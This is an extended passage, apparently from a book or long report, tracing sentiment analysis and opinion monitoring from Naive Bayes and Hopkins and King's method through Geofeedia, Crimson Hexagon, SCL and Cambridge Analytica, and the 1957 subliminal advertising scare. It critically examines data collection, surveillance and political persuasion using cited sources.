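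Statisticians call this method Naive Bayes. It is naive because it treats each word as a separate clue. "Special" and "effects" usually appear together in film reviews, but the program counts them as two pieces of evidence. Pang and colleagues point out that this assumption is plainly false but that the method still does surprisingly well. In their test it got 81% of reviews right. The best of the three methods got 82.9%. It treats each review as a point in a space with one dimension for every word, and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two kinds of review. The programs did better when they recorded only whether a word appeared, not how often.

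At the time, similar programs could sort texts by topic with an accuracy of 90% or more. Opinions are harder to sort, partly because people often imply them, as the owner of the broken-down car does in Liu's textbook, and partly because the order of a text matters. Pang and Lee quote a film review that lists a great plot, a first-grade cast and a good performance by Sylvester Stallone before concluding that the film can't hold up. A program that multiplies ratios would classify this review as highly positive. The same words can also express opposite opinions about different subjects. "Go read the book" is praise in a book review but usually a complaint in a film review.

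Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* presented a way to classify reviews without labelled examples. His program picked out phrases containing adjectives or adverbs and used a search engine to measure whether each phrase was more closely associated with the word "excellent" or with "poor". If a review's phrases leaned towards "excellent" on average, the program marked it as a recommendation. It classified 74% of 410 Epinions reviews correctly, with 84% for cars and 66% for films. Today's language models can do this from a one-line instruction, without labelled examples or a search engine. They seldom mistake a favourable review for an unfavourable one, and they can usually identify which feature the reviewer disliked and tell whether she was being sarcastic.

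In the 2000s, a firm that moved from analysing opinions about cameras to opinions about cars or political candidates generally needed new examples that people had read and labelled by hand. This made each new subject expensive, so methods that needed only a small labelled sample were attractive.

### Measuring the share without sorting the posts

A brand manager wants to know what share of all posts is favourable and whether that share is rising, and seldom cares about any one post. A pollster or a president's staff would ask the same questions. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, showed that a program can sort individual texts well and still get the share badly wrong, and they developed a way to estimate the share directly.

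Suppose people read a small sample of posts about a phone and find the word "great" in 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones. A computer then searches the full collection, perhaps a million posts, and finds "great" in 44% of them. If *p* is the share of all posts that are positive, then:

0.44 = 0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

The only value that fits is *p* = 0.4, so 40% of the posts are positive. The computer calculates this share without classifying any individual post.

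The obvious alternative, counting every post with "great" in it as positive, gives the right share only when positive and negative posts are equally common, because only then do its mistakes cancel out. The error grows as opinion moves further from an even split. Here the count gives 44% when the true share is 40%. If the phone starts catching fire and the true share falls to 10%, "great" will still appear in 26% of posts (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so a manager using the count will see a fall of 18 points instead of 30. The rule classifies about 80% of individual posts correctly in both cases.

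The full method uses many words and allows more than two categories. Three words can appear in a post in eight combinations, from none to all three, and each combination gives another equation like the one above. The program finds the shares that best fit all the equations, then repeats this with other sets of words and averages the results.

The method depends on people continuing to use words as they did in the sample. If owners of the burning phone start to write "great, another fire", the word "great" might appear in 40% of negative posts instead of 20%. If 40% of posts were actually positive, "great" would then appear in 56% of all posts, and the program, using the old figures, would report that 60% were positive. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, identify this as a weakness of the original method,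 along with categories whose language is too similar. They offer a version meant to reduce the problem, which they tested on 73 data sets.

The share of posts that express an opinion, even when measured correctly, can also differ from the share of people who hold it. Pang and Lee cite a survey of the 31% of American adults who followed the 2006 elections online and discussed them by e-mail. Only 8% of them had posted political commentary of their own, so a program that analyzed all of it would have covered about one adult in forty.

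Hopkins and King wrote for political scientists, and one of their demonstrations tracked what thousands of people said each day about the US presidency. According to King's page for the article, it led to the formation of Crimson Hexagon, a Boston company he founded in 2007, three years before the article appeared in a journal. A US patent on the method followed in 2012.

### From listening to speaking

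By 2008 vendors were selling many monitoring services under names such as "buzz monitoring" and "online anthropology". In January of that year the research firm Aberdeen Group published a survey of more than 250 companies that used them. Pang and Lee quote its finding that 67% of the companies also contributed to the conversations they monitored, while the rest only watched. Some 39% contributed frequently. Companies' reasons for contributing included collecting feedback, rewarding loyal customers, correcting misinformation, and trying "to sway opinion".

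This is good evidence that listening and speaking went together, but weaker evidence that one led to the other. An energetic public relations department may lead a company both to buy monitoring software and to talk to customers. The survey's sponsor also had an interest in the results. According to MediaPost's *Best-in-Class Companies More Likely to Use Social Media Monitoring* (2008), Andiamo Systems, which sold measurements of word of mouth, underwrote the report. The percentages also don't separate companies that replied under their own names from any that hid their identity. Pang and Lee noticed that some might do so, and mention "sock puppets", an earlier name for personas.

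Other sources from the same year support the link. In April 2008, Forrester's *Three key applications for brand monitoring* listed learning about customers, measuring social media, and finding influential people "in order to participate in online conversations" as the three things the market now offered. Jeff Zabin, who co-wrote the Aberdeen report, quotes a communications manager at Chrysler who used monitoring as a "barometer" for how far the company's messages had spread and whether its tactics were working. Chrysler was checking its own persuasion, as a political campaign does when it polls after a round of phone calls.

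None of this is sinister as long as the company signs its replies. The computer maker whose customers wrongly believe that drivers are unavailable ought to correct them, and it would look odd if it paid to learn of the mistake and then kept quiet. But once firms treated monitoring discussions and taking part in them as one service, it was easy to move on to selling influence for hire.

### Geofeedia and the police

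A firm could also sell the same software to new kinds of customers. Geofeedia, a Chicago company with an office in Indianapolis, sold a tool that showed social media posts in real time by the location they were sent from. Its customers were companies, news organisations and police forces, according to IBJ's *Social analytics firm Geofeedia hit by data crackdown*. A shop might use such a tool to see what visitors were posting, and an editor might use it to find witnesses to a fire. Geofeedia's revenue grew by 300% between 2014 and 2015, and it raised $17 million from investors in 2016, according to IBJ's *Geofeedia cuts Indy marketing operations in reorganization, loses local leader*.

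The police contracts became public because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California sent public records requests to 63 law enforcement agencies in the state. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, described the results in October 2016. In e-mails to police, Geofeedia's salespeople had advertised special access to Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. One wrote that the product had "covered Ferguson/Mike Brown nationally with great success", a reference to the protests after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot an unarmed Black teenager in 2014. Another told police about a confidential agreement with Facebook.

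Facebook had supplied Geofeedia with a ranked feed of public posts on any chosen topic, including hashtags, events and places. Facebook had designed the feed for media companies and brands. Instagram supplied a stream of public posts with their locations, and Twitter, through a subsidiary, supplied a searchable database of tweets. Someone who publicly posted a photograph from a march may well have known that a newspaper could use it, but she was much less likely to expect a police department to receive it through a service for advertisers.

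How far police used the tool against protesters is partly uncertain. Cagle states definitely that police did so in Oakland and Baltimore. Fortune (2016) added Ferguson, but Cagle mentions Ferguson only as part of a sales pitch, which is weaker evidence of what officers there did. Naked Security's *Crimson Hexagon banned by Facebook over user data concern* states that police used maps of this kind to identify protesters and in some cases arrest them soon after they posted. The number of police clients is also unclear. Cagle cites a company claim of 500 law enforcement and public safety clients, whereas MIT Technology Review reports "at least 500 clients" without saying that all were police.

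Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's data feeds on 19 September, after the ACLU showed them its findings. Facebook said the firm had broken its terms of service, according to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access (Update)* (2016). Twitter had already tightened its contract with Geofeedia in February, but in July the firm was still promoting its product as a way to monitor protests. Twitter suspended Geofeedia's access on 11 October, the day the ACLU published. Geofeedia then dismissed 31 of its 60 employees, as IBTimes UK's *CIA-backed firm that aided police surveillance axes staff* reported. Its chief executive, Phil Harris, said the company was not "created to impact civil liberties" and would change direction.

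No court stopped police forces from buying the product. The three platforms could end the business because they controlled the data, but they did so only after an outside group had read thousands of pages of public records. In March 2017 Facebook banned developers from using its data for surveillance.

### Crimson Hexagon's government customers

Crimson Hexagon was a more conventional company than Geofeedia. Fortune's *Facebook Suspends App Tied to Researcher Running Election Study* (2018) lists the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, Adidas and General Mills among its clients. It collected public posts from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, blogs and forums, and claimed to hold more than a trillion of them. Clients used the posts to track how people felt about a brand, the kind of task King's method was designed for.

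In July 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that governments had been asking such questions too. The firm had signed at least 22 contracts with US agencies since 2014, worth more than $800,000 in total. At roughly $36,000 each, they sound more like software subscriptions than an intelligence programme. Naked Security names the State Department, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which followed online discussion of disasters. The firm had also tried and failed to win a Defense Department contract to monitor the Islamic State online. In 2016 it negotiated with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, but withdrew because Twitter objected.

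The foreign customers attracted more attention. In 2014 a Russian nonprofit with ties to the Kremlin, the Civil Society Development Fund, used the platform to study what Russians thought of Vladimir Putin's government, according to RFE/RL's *Facebook Suspends Analytical Firm With Alleged Ties To Russia*. That year, Turkey used it in deciding to shut down Twitter briefly amid public dissent, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Suspends Analytics Firm Over Data Use Concerns*, which summarises the Journal's report. The claim about Turkey rests on unnamed sources and does not show how much the software contributed to a decision the government might have made anyway.

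The Journal had sent Facebook questions about these contracts in mid-July. Facebook replied that it had not known of some of them, and on 20 July it suspended the firm's access while it investigated. According to NDTV (2018), Facebook had not approved the government contracts in advance. The Cambridge Analytica news had badly embarrassed Facebook four months earlier, and it had less patience with surprises from firms that used its data.

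Crimson Hexagon rejected the comparison with Cambridge Analytica. Chris Bingham, its chief technology officer, wrote that what Cambridge Analytica did was "explicitly illegal", while his firm collected only public posts, with the platforms' consent. In a statement quoted in WBUR's *Facebook Suspends Boston Analytics Firm Crimson Hexagon* (2018), he said that government clients, like other clients, wanted "a broad-based and aggregate understanding" of public opinion. Facebook's early findings showed no sign that the firm had obtained data improperly, though NDTV mentions that it apparently once received private Instagram data by mistake.

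Bingham's defence deals well with how the firm got its data but much less well with what a client could do with the results. King's method produces totals, so it is poorly suited to picking out a dissident, and a government that wants only totals can truthfully say it is not watching any individual. But totals can show that opinion on a website is turning against the government, which can then block the site if it controls the network. If the Journal's sources were right, this happened in Turkey, and a rule against surveillance would not clearly have covered it. The block harmed everyone who used Twitter in Turkey, whether or not their posts had been collected.

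The public reports do not show Crimson Hexagon spreading messages for anyone. Its clients learned what people thought, and any action they then took was their own. The firm is therefore a mild case of drift, in which a commercial product reached new customers almost unchanged. VentureBeat notes that even public posts, when collected in bulk, can reveal a good deal about how groups with similar political or religious interests behave.

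Facebook restored the firm's access in August, after less than four weeks. CNN (2018) reported the firm's statement that the investigation had found no use of Facebook data for government surveillance. Facebook confirmed only that it had reinstated the firm, and thanked it for cooperating. Facebook kept working throughout with King, who was leading a project that gave researchers access to anonymised Facebook data for studies of elections.

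Dan Shore, the chief financial officer, wrote that many of Facebook's questions had concerned government customers, which made up less than 5% of the business, according to BGR. He added that, to the firm's knowledge, none of them had used the platform to surveil any person or group. Until then, the firm had mainly vetted these customers before they signed. Shore promised that it would also monitor them afterwards, but did not explain how.

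## SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica, 1990 to 2018

Cambridge Analytica belonged to the SCL Group, a British business that had sold persuasion services since about 1990. Unlike Crimson Hexagon, Cambridge Analytica did not start from a monitoring product, and SCL gathered data on individuals on a large scale only in its last few years.

SCL's founder, Nigel Oakes, was a former disc jockey who, by his own account, had produced television in Monte Carlo and worked for the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1989 he started Behavioural Dynamics, which advised companies on audience psychology and grew into an events business. Powerbase, a website about lobbying and public relations, reprints newspaper and trade magazine coverage of him from that period on its page *Nigel Oakes*. One subsidiary advised shops on layout, lighting and background noise. Oakes claimed that shoplifting in one shopping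 centre fell by 34% after it played announcements containing subtle references to security guards. Another subsidiary, launched in 1992, sold smells. Oakes said a faint smell of coconut and rum would bring a travel agency more foreign bookings.

Oakes told the magazine *Marketing* that year, "We use the same techniques as Aristotle and Hitler," meaning that he appealed to emotion. David Booth, a psychologist at Birmingham University, told a newspaper that there had been remarkably little research into whether pleasant smells made people buy things. SCL's website later stated that Oakes had studied psychology at University College London. The college had no record of him, and the claim disappeared from the site after the college wrote to him.

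### A newsroom in Jakarta

By the late 1990s Oakes was offering his services to politicians. In June 2000 he met the family of Abdurrahman Wahid, the president of Indonesia, whose popularity had collapsed within nine months of his taking office. The family paid him between $300,000 and $2 million, according to various reports. *Old Etonian smoothie fails to buff Indonesian leader's image* (Lloyd Parry, 2000) describes how Oakes fitted out a room in Jakarta, officially called the Jakarta International Media Research Centre, with 25 computers, 16 flat screens and two giant televisions. Staff searched the internet and analysed news stories from home and abroad while influential Indonesians watched them through one-way glass. One employee said the staff didn't know the purpose of it all.

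The centre monitored the media, but it was also a front. *PR man quits after scrutiny* (Mann, 2000) reports that it posed as an independent monitoring agency while quietly campaigning for Wahid. Television commercials about religious and ethnic harmony appeared in the name of a "Foundation of Independent Journalists". The centre also held a seminar on journalistic ethics without telling participants that the presidential palace was paying for it. Because the sponsor was hidden, this was an influence operation, even if a plea for harmony is harmless. Oakes told The Sunday Times that the commercials were non-political and that he had been "completely open and above board". The same article noted that viewers did not know the government had paid for them.

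It is doubtful how much of this was opinion monitoring. One Indonesian visitor thought the room was "just like a movie set to impress the clients". Press attacks on Wahid eased somewhat over the two months, but Lloyd Parry left open whether Oakes had anything to do with it. After The Asian Wall Street Journal questioned the centre's role, staff carried out the televisions and Oakes left for Singapore. Some years later SCL Elections, the group's campaign business, boasted of the work. Byline, a British news site, quotes a sales pitch by Alexander Nix, who ran SCL Elections, that listed both Wahid and his predecessor, Jusuf Habibie, among the presidents it had "helped", although Habibie had turned Oakes down.

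### Armies and elections

Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL) registered as a company in July 2005 and appeared at a London arms fair that September as a supplier of psychological operations, according to Powerbase's *Strategic Communication Laboratories*. SCL told military clients on its website that demand for its services came from people who had tried "traditional marketing techniques" on wars, civil strife and riots, and failed. This was nearly the reverse of Kotler and Levy's 1969 proposal that methods for selling soap would also work for ideas. SCL offered a secret method that it said had cost $20 million to develop. It also listed past jobs without naming the clients. One was an Asian country's security centre, which could override all national radio and television in a crisis.

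SCL hired lobbyists in 2007 to help it win contracts from the Pentagon. Emma Briant, a propaganda scholar who studied the group for a decade, reports in *Three Explanatory Essays Giving Context and Analysis to Submitted Evidence* that Oakes later told her it had worked for a Pentagon programme against roadside bombs. In 2008 SCL trained members of Singapore's military, partly through a live project to raise support for national service. Britain's defence laboratory evaluated SCL's method in 2011 and 2014, with inconclusive results both times, according to Briant's opinion article *Governments Have Failed to Learn from the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2020), published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

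SCL's election work went beyond communication to tactics that required no data on individual voters. OCCRP reports that in St Kitts, SCL had someone offer the opposition leader a $1 million bribe, secretly filmed him accepting it, and showed the film at a rally. In a 2010 pitch to Kenyan politicians, SCL said that "occasionally the solution is not communication but intervention", such as the "discovery" of an opponent's corruption.

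Oakes was sceptical of such data. In January 2012 he lectured at the US State Department on common mistakes in influence campaigns. According to the summary accompanying the Behavioural Dynamics Institute's *Nigel Oakes Lecture at CSCC, Department of State*, these included targeting individuals or audience segments instead of groups, and using surveys to analyse an audience. Within three years his companies were doing both on a large scale.

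The change came from the political side of the business, which Nix ran. Cambridge Analytica was formed in Delaware in December 2013 to sell voter profiling and marketing in the United States, with money from the Mercers, a family of Republican donors. It was formally separate from SCL Elections, but the two shared officers and employees, and UNSW's *Understanding Mass Influence* (2023), an Australian case study, notes that British investigators concluded they were in practice the same company.

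### What Facebook likes reveal

Cambridge Analytica wanted to know voters' personalities without asking them, which the makers of the VALS questionnaire could not do. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had just shown a way to do this. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) drew on data from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality. The volunteers shared their profiles and the pages they had "liked", and most completed a personality questionnaire.

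The likes form a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 pages, with a 1 wherever a volunteer has liked a page. About 997 of every 1,000 cells are empty, and few columns are very useful on their own. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds pages that the same people tend to like, to condense the 55,814 columns into 100 new ones called components. Each page has a weight on each component, and a volunteer's score on a component is roughly the sum of the weights of the pages they have liked.

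In an invented example, an art museum has a weight of 0.6 on one component, a poetry page 0.5 and a truck-racing page −0.4. Maya likes the museum and the poetry page, so she scores 1.1. Tom likes the museum and the truck-racing page, so he scores 0.2. The computer calculates these scores without a name for the component.

The next step is a regression, which uses the volunteers' questionnaires to work out how strongly each component goes with a trait:

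trait = *α* + *β*₁ × component 1 + … + *β*₁₀₀ × component 100

If the formula for openness to experience were 50 + 10 × the component above, Maya's predicted openness would be 61 and Tom's 52. The researchers can then apply the formula to anybody whose likes they know, including people who never answered the questionnaire.

Many of the likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious link to it. "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", each of which was only slightly informative.

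Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 95% for a Black and a white American. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that scored 85% on such pairs would typically be right about three times in four if it had to label users one at a time.

The difference is much greater for a rare trait. About 4% of the men in the sample counted as gay. Among 1,000 men from the sample, a model with a score of 88% might label 34 of the 43 gay men as gay, along with about 190 straight men, so most of the men it labelled gay would be straight. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies and governments could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their consent, and that even incorrect predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life.

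Personality was harder to predict than politics. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no higher than 0.30 for the other three traits. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in people's scores. The researchers pointed out that this was nearly as good as the questionnaire, since the scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.50. But their questionnaire was a short form with 20 questions. Matthew Hindman, who studies digital audiences, gives a figure of 0.7 to 0.8 for repeated personality tests in *How Cambridge Analytica's Facebook targeting model really worked*, published in The Conversation.

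### Kogan's app

Early in 2014 SCL's representatives approached psychologists at Cambridge about turning this research into a business, and one of them, Aleksandr Kogan, agreed. He invited Kosinski and Stillwell to join him, but the collaboration did not happen. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Kosinski later taught, states that Kosinski never worked for Cambridge Analytica. Kosinski reportedly suspected Kogan of copying the model. Kogan replied that he had built his own model with his own data.

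Kogan also had access to Facebook data that SCL could no longer get elsewhere. Facebook allowed applications to collect data on the friends of anyone who installed them, without asking the friends. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this access, immediately for new applications and after a year for existing ones. Kogan already had an application from his university laboratory. On 4 June his new company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL Elections to collect Facebook data in 11 states, score people's personalities, and match them to voter records.

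The fullest account of what followed is in two US Federal Trade Commission documents, the *Complaint* against Kogan and Nix and the 2019 ruling on Cambridge Analytica, *Opinion of the Commission*, by Commissioner Noah Phillips. The company was bankrupt by then and did not contest the facts, so they were never tested at a hearing.

SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid more than $500,000 for the project. In the summer of 2014 the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves, for a few dollars each, to answer questions about their personality, voting habits and views on controversial issues. Cambridge Analytica added questions about national security because one of its clients was interested in the subject. The survey then asked participants to give the application access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that the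 application would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information".

The application did not collect participants' names, but it did collect their Facebook user IDs, permanent numbers that lead to a person's profile. From participants' friends, who were never asked or promised anything, it also collected names, sex, birth dates, cities and likes. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the application, which gave it access to data on 50 to 65 million of their friends.

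Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train his model, as the Cambridge researchers had done, and then applied it to their friends. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages. In January 2015 SCL ordered data for the other 39 states. That spring it received the data Kogan had used to train the model and a record of whether each person had liked any of about 500 pages SCL had chosen.

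Kogan disputes part of this. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Researcher Kogan Disputes Facebook's Data Leak Story*, he says Facebook named the wrong application. He says the one it banned, thisisyourdigitallife, was a later version with a few hundred users, and that an earlier version supplied SCL's data. He also says both had clear terms of service. The users' friends, however, never saw any terms.

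Nix defended his company by pointing to Barack Obama's campaigns. The comparison is partly fair, because Obama's 2012 app also collected friends' data with Facebook's permission. But the people who installed that app knew they were helping Obama, while Kogan's participants thought they were taking a paid survey and had no reason to expect a political consultancy to receive the results.

### From a Facebook profile to an advertisement

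The main source for what happened next inside SCL is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Its staff seized the company's equipment in 2018 and reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior people refused interviews. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported her staff's findings in a letter to Parliament in October 2020. ICO (2020) gives worldwide totals somewhat higher than the American ones, with about 300,000 users of the application and, by Facebook's estimate, up to 87 million people in all, or some 290 people for each person who agreed to take part.

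SCL already had a voter file with consumer data attached. It matched Kogan's records to that file by name, date of birth and location, which explains why the application collected those details about friends. The first batches, in autumn 2014, covered 2.1 million voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

After matching, a voter's record might contain their voter ID, address and age, how often they voted, how likely they were to be a Republican, their purchases, and their predicted personality. SCL's analysts then applied machine learning to the matched records to predict further scores for partisanship and other matters from likes for Facebook pages such as "the Bible", "National Rifle Association" and "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". They used the scores to group similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements. AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor, placed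 some of SCL's advertisements on Facebook. It had also built Ripon, the software that SCL's clients used to organise doorstep, telephone and e-mail canvassing in the 2014 midterm elections.

The soda company and the candidate followed this same six-step cycle. The new parts were that Cambridge Analytica inferred people's personalities instead of measuring them and got the data for this from their friends.

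### The data inventory of September 2015

The ICO's investigators found evidence of what the company held in September 2015. The list is incomplete, but it gives a good idea of the proportions:

| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files from L2 and DataTrust | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
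| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Facebook friendship network | not given | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |
| Comments and likes from members of ForAmerica, a conservative group | not given | 31 million |
| E-mails from Infogroup and DataTrust | not given | 30 million and 26 million |
| Surveys about the Republican primaries | not given | 80,000 |

There were also election results from the company Magellan, with about 20 data points for each census tract.

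SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which Denham thought might be an exaggeration. No data set covered more than 160 million people, and a person who appeared in every set with a stated count would have had 4,130 data points. These counts are rough. Those for the purchased data imply a total of nearly 400 billion data points, about three times an estimate quoted elsewhere in Denham's letter.

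SCL's database was an ordinary commercial voter database to which the company had added Facebook data for about a fifth of the people in it. Most of the material was on sale to anyone. Facebook likes made up about 4% of the data points, and the personality scores far less than 1%, though a data point about a magazine subscription may be much less useful than a like.

### What the regulator concluded about the methods

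Denham found that SCL's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The analysts downloaded free software libraries of standard algorithms, such as scikit, tried many combinations of settings, and kept whichever predicted best. Data scientists commonly work this way, and she saw nothing proprietary to SCL in the process.

Denham also thought the predictions' accuracy was probably "much lower" for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. With 570 likes to choose from, a model can easily pick up chance patterns, a problem Nickerson and Rogers had warned campaigns about. Kosinski and colleagues guarded against this by testing each prediction on people left out of the training. The ICO did not measure the drop in accuracy, and Denham's letter doesn't give an accuracy figure for SCL's own models.

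Kogan told Hindman that his predictions correlated with actual personality scores at about 0.3 on all five traits. According to *Kogan*, AdExchanger's report of his 2018 testimony to the US Senate, he got all five traits right for about 1% of people and all five wrong for 5 or 6%. If his errors on different traits were independent, he was right about four times in ten on each trait. He said he would have done better by assuming that everyone was average.

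Kogan had an obvious motive to belittle his own work during the scandal, as Hindman points out, but independent research suggests he was roughly right. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues pooled studies that predicted the same traits from people's online traces and found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

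In internal messages, SCL staff expressed some scepticism about whether the processing was accurate or reliable, and concern that the company's public statements did not match what it was doing. In Research Live (2017), a market research publication, the company said that typical advertising raised support for a candidate by about 3% a week and that its individual modelling had raised it by 12%. It did not publish the data, and independent tests of such targeting came later.

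### Did Donald Trump's campaign use it?

Nix first said that Cambridge Analytica had used personality targeting for Trump in 2016. He later denied this, saying it had used the method only for Ted Cruz, a rival in the Republican primaries, and for commercial and foreign clients. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018) notes that executives had told The New York Times the same more than a year before. Brittany Kaiser, the company's director of business development, was vaguer, telling Briant in an interview that "everything was used in everything", though less than some people supposed.

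Hindman offers a way to reconcile these statements. Kogan's model compressed likes into components that mixed personality with age, sex, education and politics. Cambridge Analytica could describe the same list of voters to a client as people with low openness and high neuroticism, or as less educated older Republican men. An executive could therefore deny targeting voters by personality while still using the model.

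Denham's staff could not determine from the digital evidence whether any campaign had used any particular part of Kogan's data. But she wrote that some of it had been used in political campaigning, including, "it is suspected", in the 2016 presidential election. Investigators also found signs that SCL had used similar models with the Republican National Committee's data.

Nix certified to Facebook in April 2017 that SCL had destroyed the data. Around that time employees ran scripts to delete it from databases and backups, but messages showed that staff were confused about how well this had worked. Deleting the data would not have deleted the models, which Hindman compares to a smaller copy of a photograph kept after the original is thrown away.

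### The European Union referendum and the argument over the letter

Denham was firmer about Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, finding that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had not taken part beyond some early enquiries, in which they analysed UK Independence Party membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. The data Kogan passed to SCL could not have helped, because it covered American voters. There were signs that SCL and GSR planned in 2014 to collect similar data on British voters, but they appear not to have gone ahead.

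In her letter, Denham described how Kogan kept using his application after Facebook refused his request for longer access, and how he passed the data on for commercial use. She reported that copies had turned up in Gmail accounts and with staff at two universities, and that SCL had been planning to move its data offshore to avoid her office's scrutiny. She wrote that the company's poor data practices would probably have led to further action against it if it had kept trading. Some commentators nevertheless took the letter as a general acquittal. Bicheno (2020), in *UK Information Commissioner confirms Cambridge Analytica was a storm in a teacup*, wrote that people with a political agenda had manufactured the scandal. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) applied its headline to the American election as well as the referendum,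 though Denham had not written that.

Ian Lucas, who had sat on the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, replied within days in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (Lucas, 2020). He pointed out that the ICO had promised a full report in 2019 but had instead sent a letter, which mostly answered the committee's questions about AggregateIQ. That firm ran digital advertising for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, and for three other groups on the same side. Facebook had at first indicated that Vote Leave and one of the others, BeLeave, had used three of the same target audiences, which would have suggested that they were sharing data. Denham accepted AggregateIQ's explanation that a junior employee had made an error and corrected it the next day, and she also relied on the firm's policy against sharing data between campaigns. Lucas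 thought this too trusting. He added that Canada's privacy regulator had found that the firm lacked adequate consent for the way it passed Vote Leave's data to Facebook, and that Denham had not said whether she agreed.

The criticism of how AggregateIQ was treated carries weight because the firm was so close to SCL. Witnesses described it as SCL's Canadian branch, and SCL had paid some of its Facebook invoices directly, though AggregateIQ insists it was only a software supplier. SCL itself may have had almost no part in the referendum while a company it had worked with closely had a large one.

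Lucas overstated his case twice, however. He wrote that Denham had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data for Trump, when she had written only that investigators suspected it. He also said that no informed inquirer had ever alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, but Briant had told Lucas's committee that whistleblowers had revealed the company's "involvement in the 'Brexit' campaign".

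The regulator's letter supports a middle position: Cambridge Analytica exaggerated its powers, but it obtained the data for its best-known product by deceiving the people who took Kogan's survey and without asking their friends. The crudeness of its methods does not excuse how it got the data. The letter has little bearing on SCL's work in Jakarta and St Kitts, because the regulator was investigating the use of personal data and SCL's deceptions there did not depend on prediction.

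### The successor firms

Cambridge Analytica and its parent filed for insolvency on 1 May 2018, about six weeks after newspapers published a former employee's account of the Facebook data. On 25 April, Gaby van den Berg, SCL's director of operations, had formed a new British company, Emic Consulting. OCCRP reports that Emic sold armed forces training courses derived from SCL's and that Oakes lectured on some of them.

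The Dutch defence ministry gave Emic two contracts in 2018 without inviting competitors, because it considered the company's training unique. One paid for research in Mali into whether local people would tell soldiers where bombs were hidden. A six-week course the next year cost €263,000. Canada's military paid Emic 615,285 Canadian dollars in 2019 to train 20 people, or about 30,000 dollars per person, and in September 2020 gave it another contract, worth 578,285 dollars. By then the Canadian government was already investigating allegations that its forces had run unauthorised operations to influence the public during the coronavirus pandemic. The article contains no evidence that Emic's training led to those operations.

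Emic's courses taught Oakes's older approach to persuading groups and did not depend on Facebook data. Britain's defence laboratory had twice failed to show that this approach worked. Lee Rowland, who had worked on the Singapore training and later for Emic, said he had no moral concerns about the courses but worried about who would use the method, and how. He stopped working for Emic in 2020. Van den Berg has denied any part in SCL's controversial campaigns, though a former senior colleague told Briant that van den Berg had worked for months on the one in St Kitts.

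In his first interview after the scandal, published in Research Live as *Cambridge Analytica parent company boss says he lacked 'ethical radar'*, Oakes compared his method to a gun and said that governments should control it as they control gun sales. The comparison also promoted the method by assuming that it worked. Other former employees have set up companies too, and Briant writes that little is known about what they do or for whom.

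## Warnings given before 2018 and what became of them

Nigel Oakes called for governments to control his methods only after his company had collapsed. By then, other people had been warning about such methods for some sixty years, in a novel, a research survey, newspaper articles and office e-mails. A warning is most useful when it is specific and reaches somebody with the power to act. Some of these warnings were false alarms, including the one that got the quickest response. We mostly remember the warnings that came true, so it is easy to be unfair to the people who received them.

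### Popcorn, 1957

In 1957 the marketing executive James Vicary claimed to have flashed the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" on the screen during showings of the film *Picnic*. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second, too short for anyone to notice. Vicary said that sales of popcorn and soda had shot up, according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*

About twenty members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, to express their fears. When the commission's chairman replied that some trade reports mentioned the technique being used on television, a congressman from Utah demanded an injunction. The trade magazine Broadcasting checked and found that no television station had used it.

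The networks and the broadcasters' association banned subliminal advertising anyway in June 1958. Later that year, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, a panel of psychologists found no "visible danger to the general public" and doubted that the technique would ever work. In 1962 Vicary admitted that his data were "too small to be meaningful". According to the encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal*, nobody has replicated any study that claimed to show such effects in a setting like advertising, and a 1996 analysis that pooled the available studies found a negligible effect. Newer research mentioned in Discover suggests that some form of the technique could work, but it does not support Vicary's figures.

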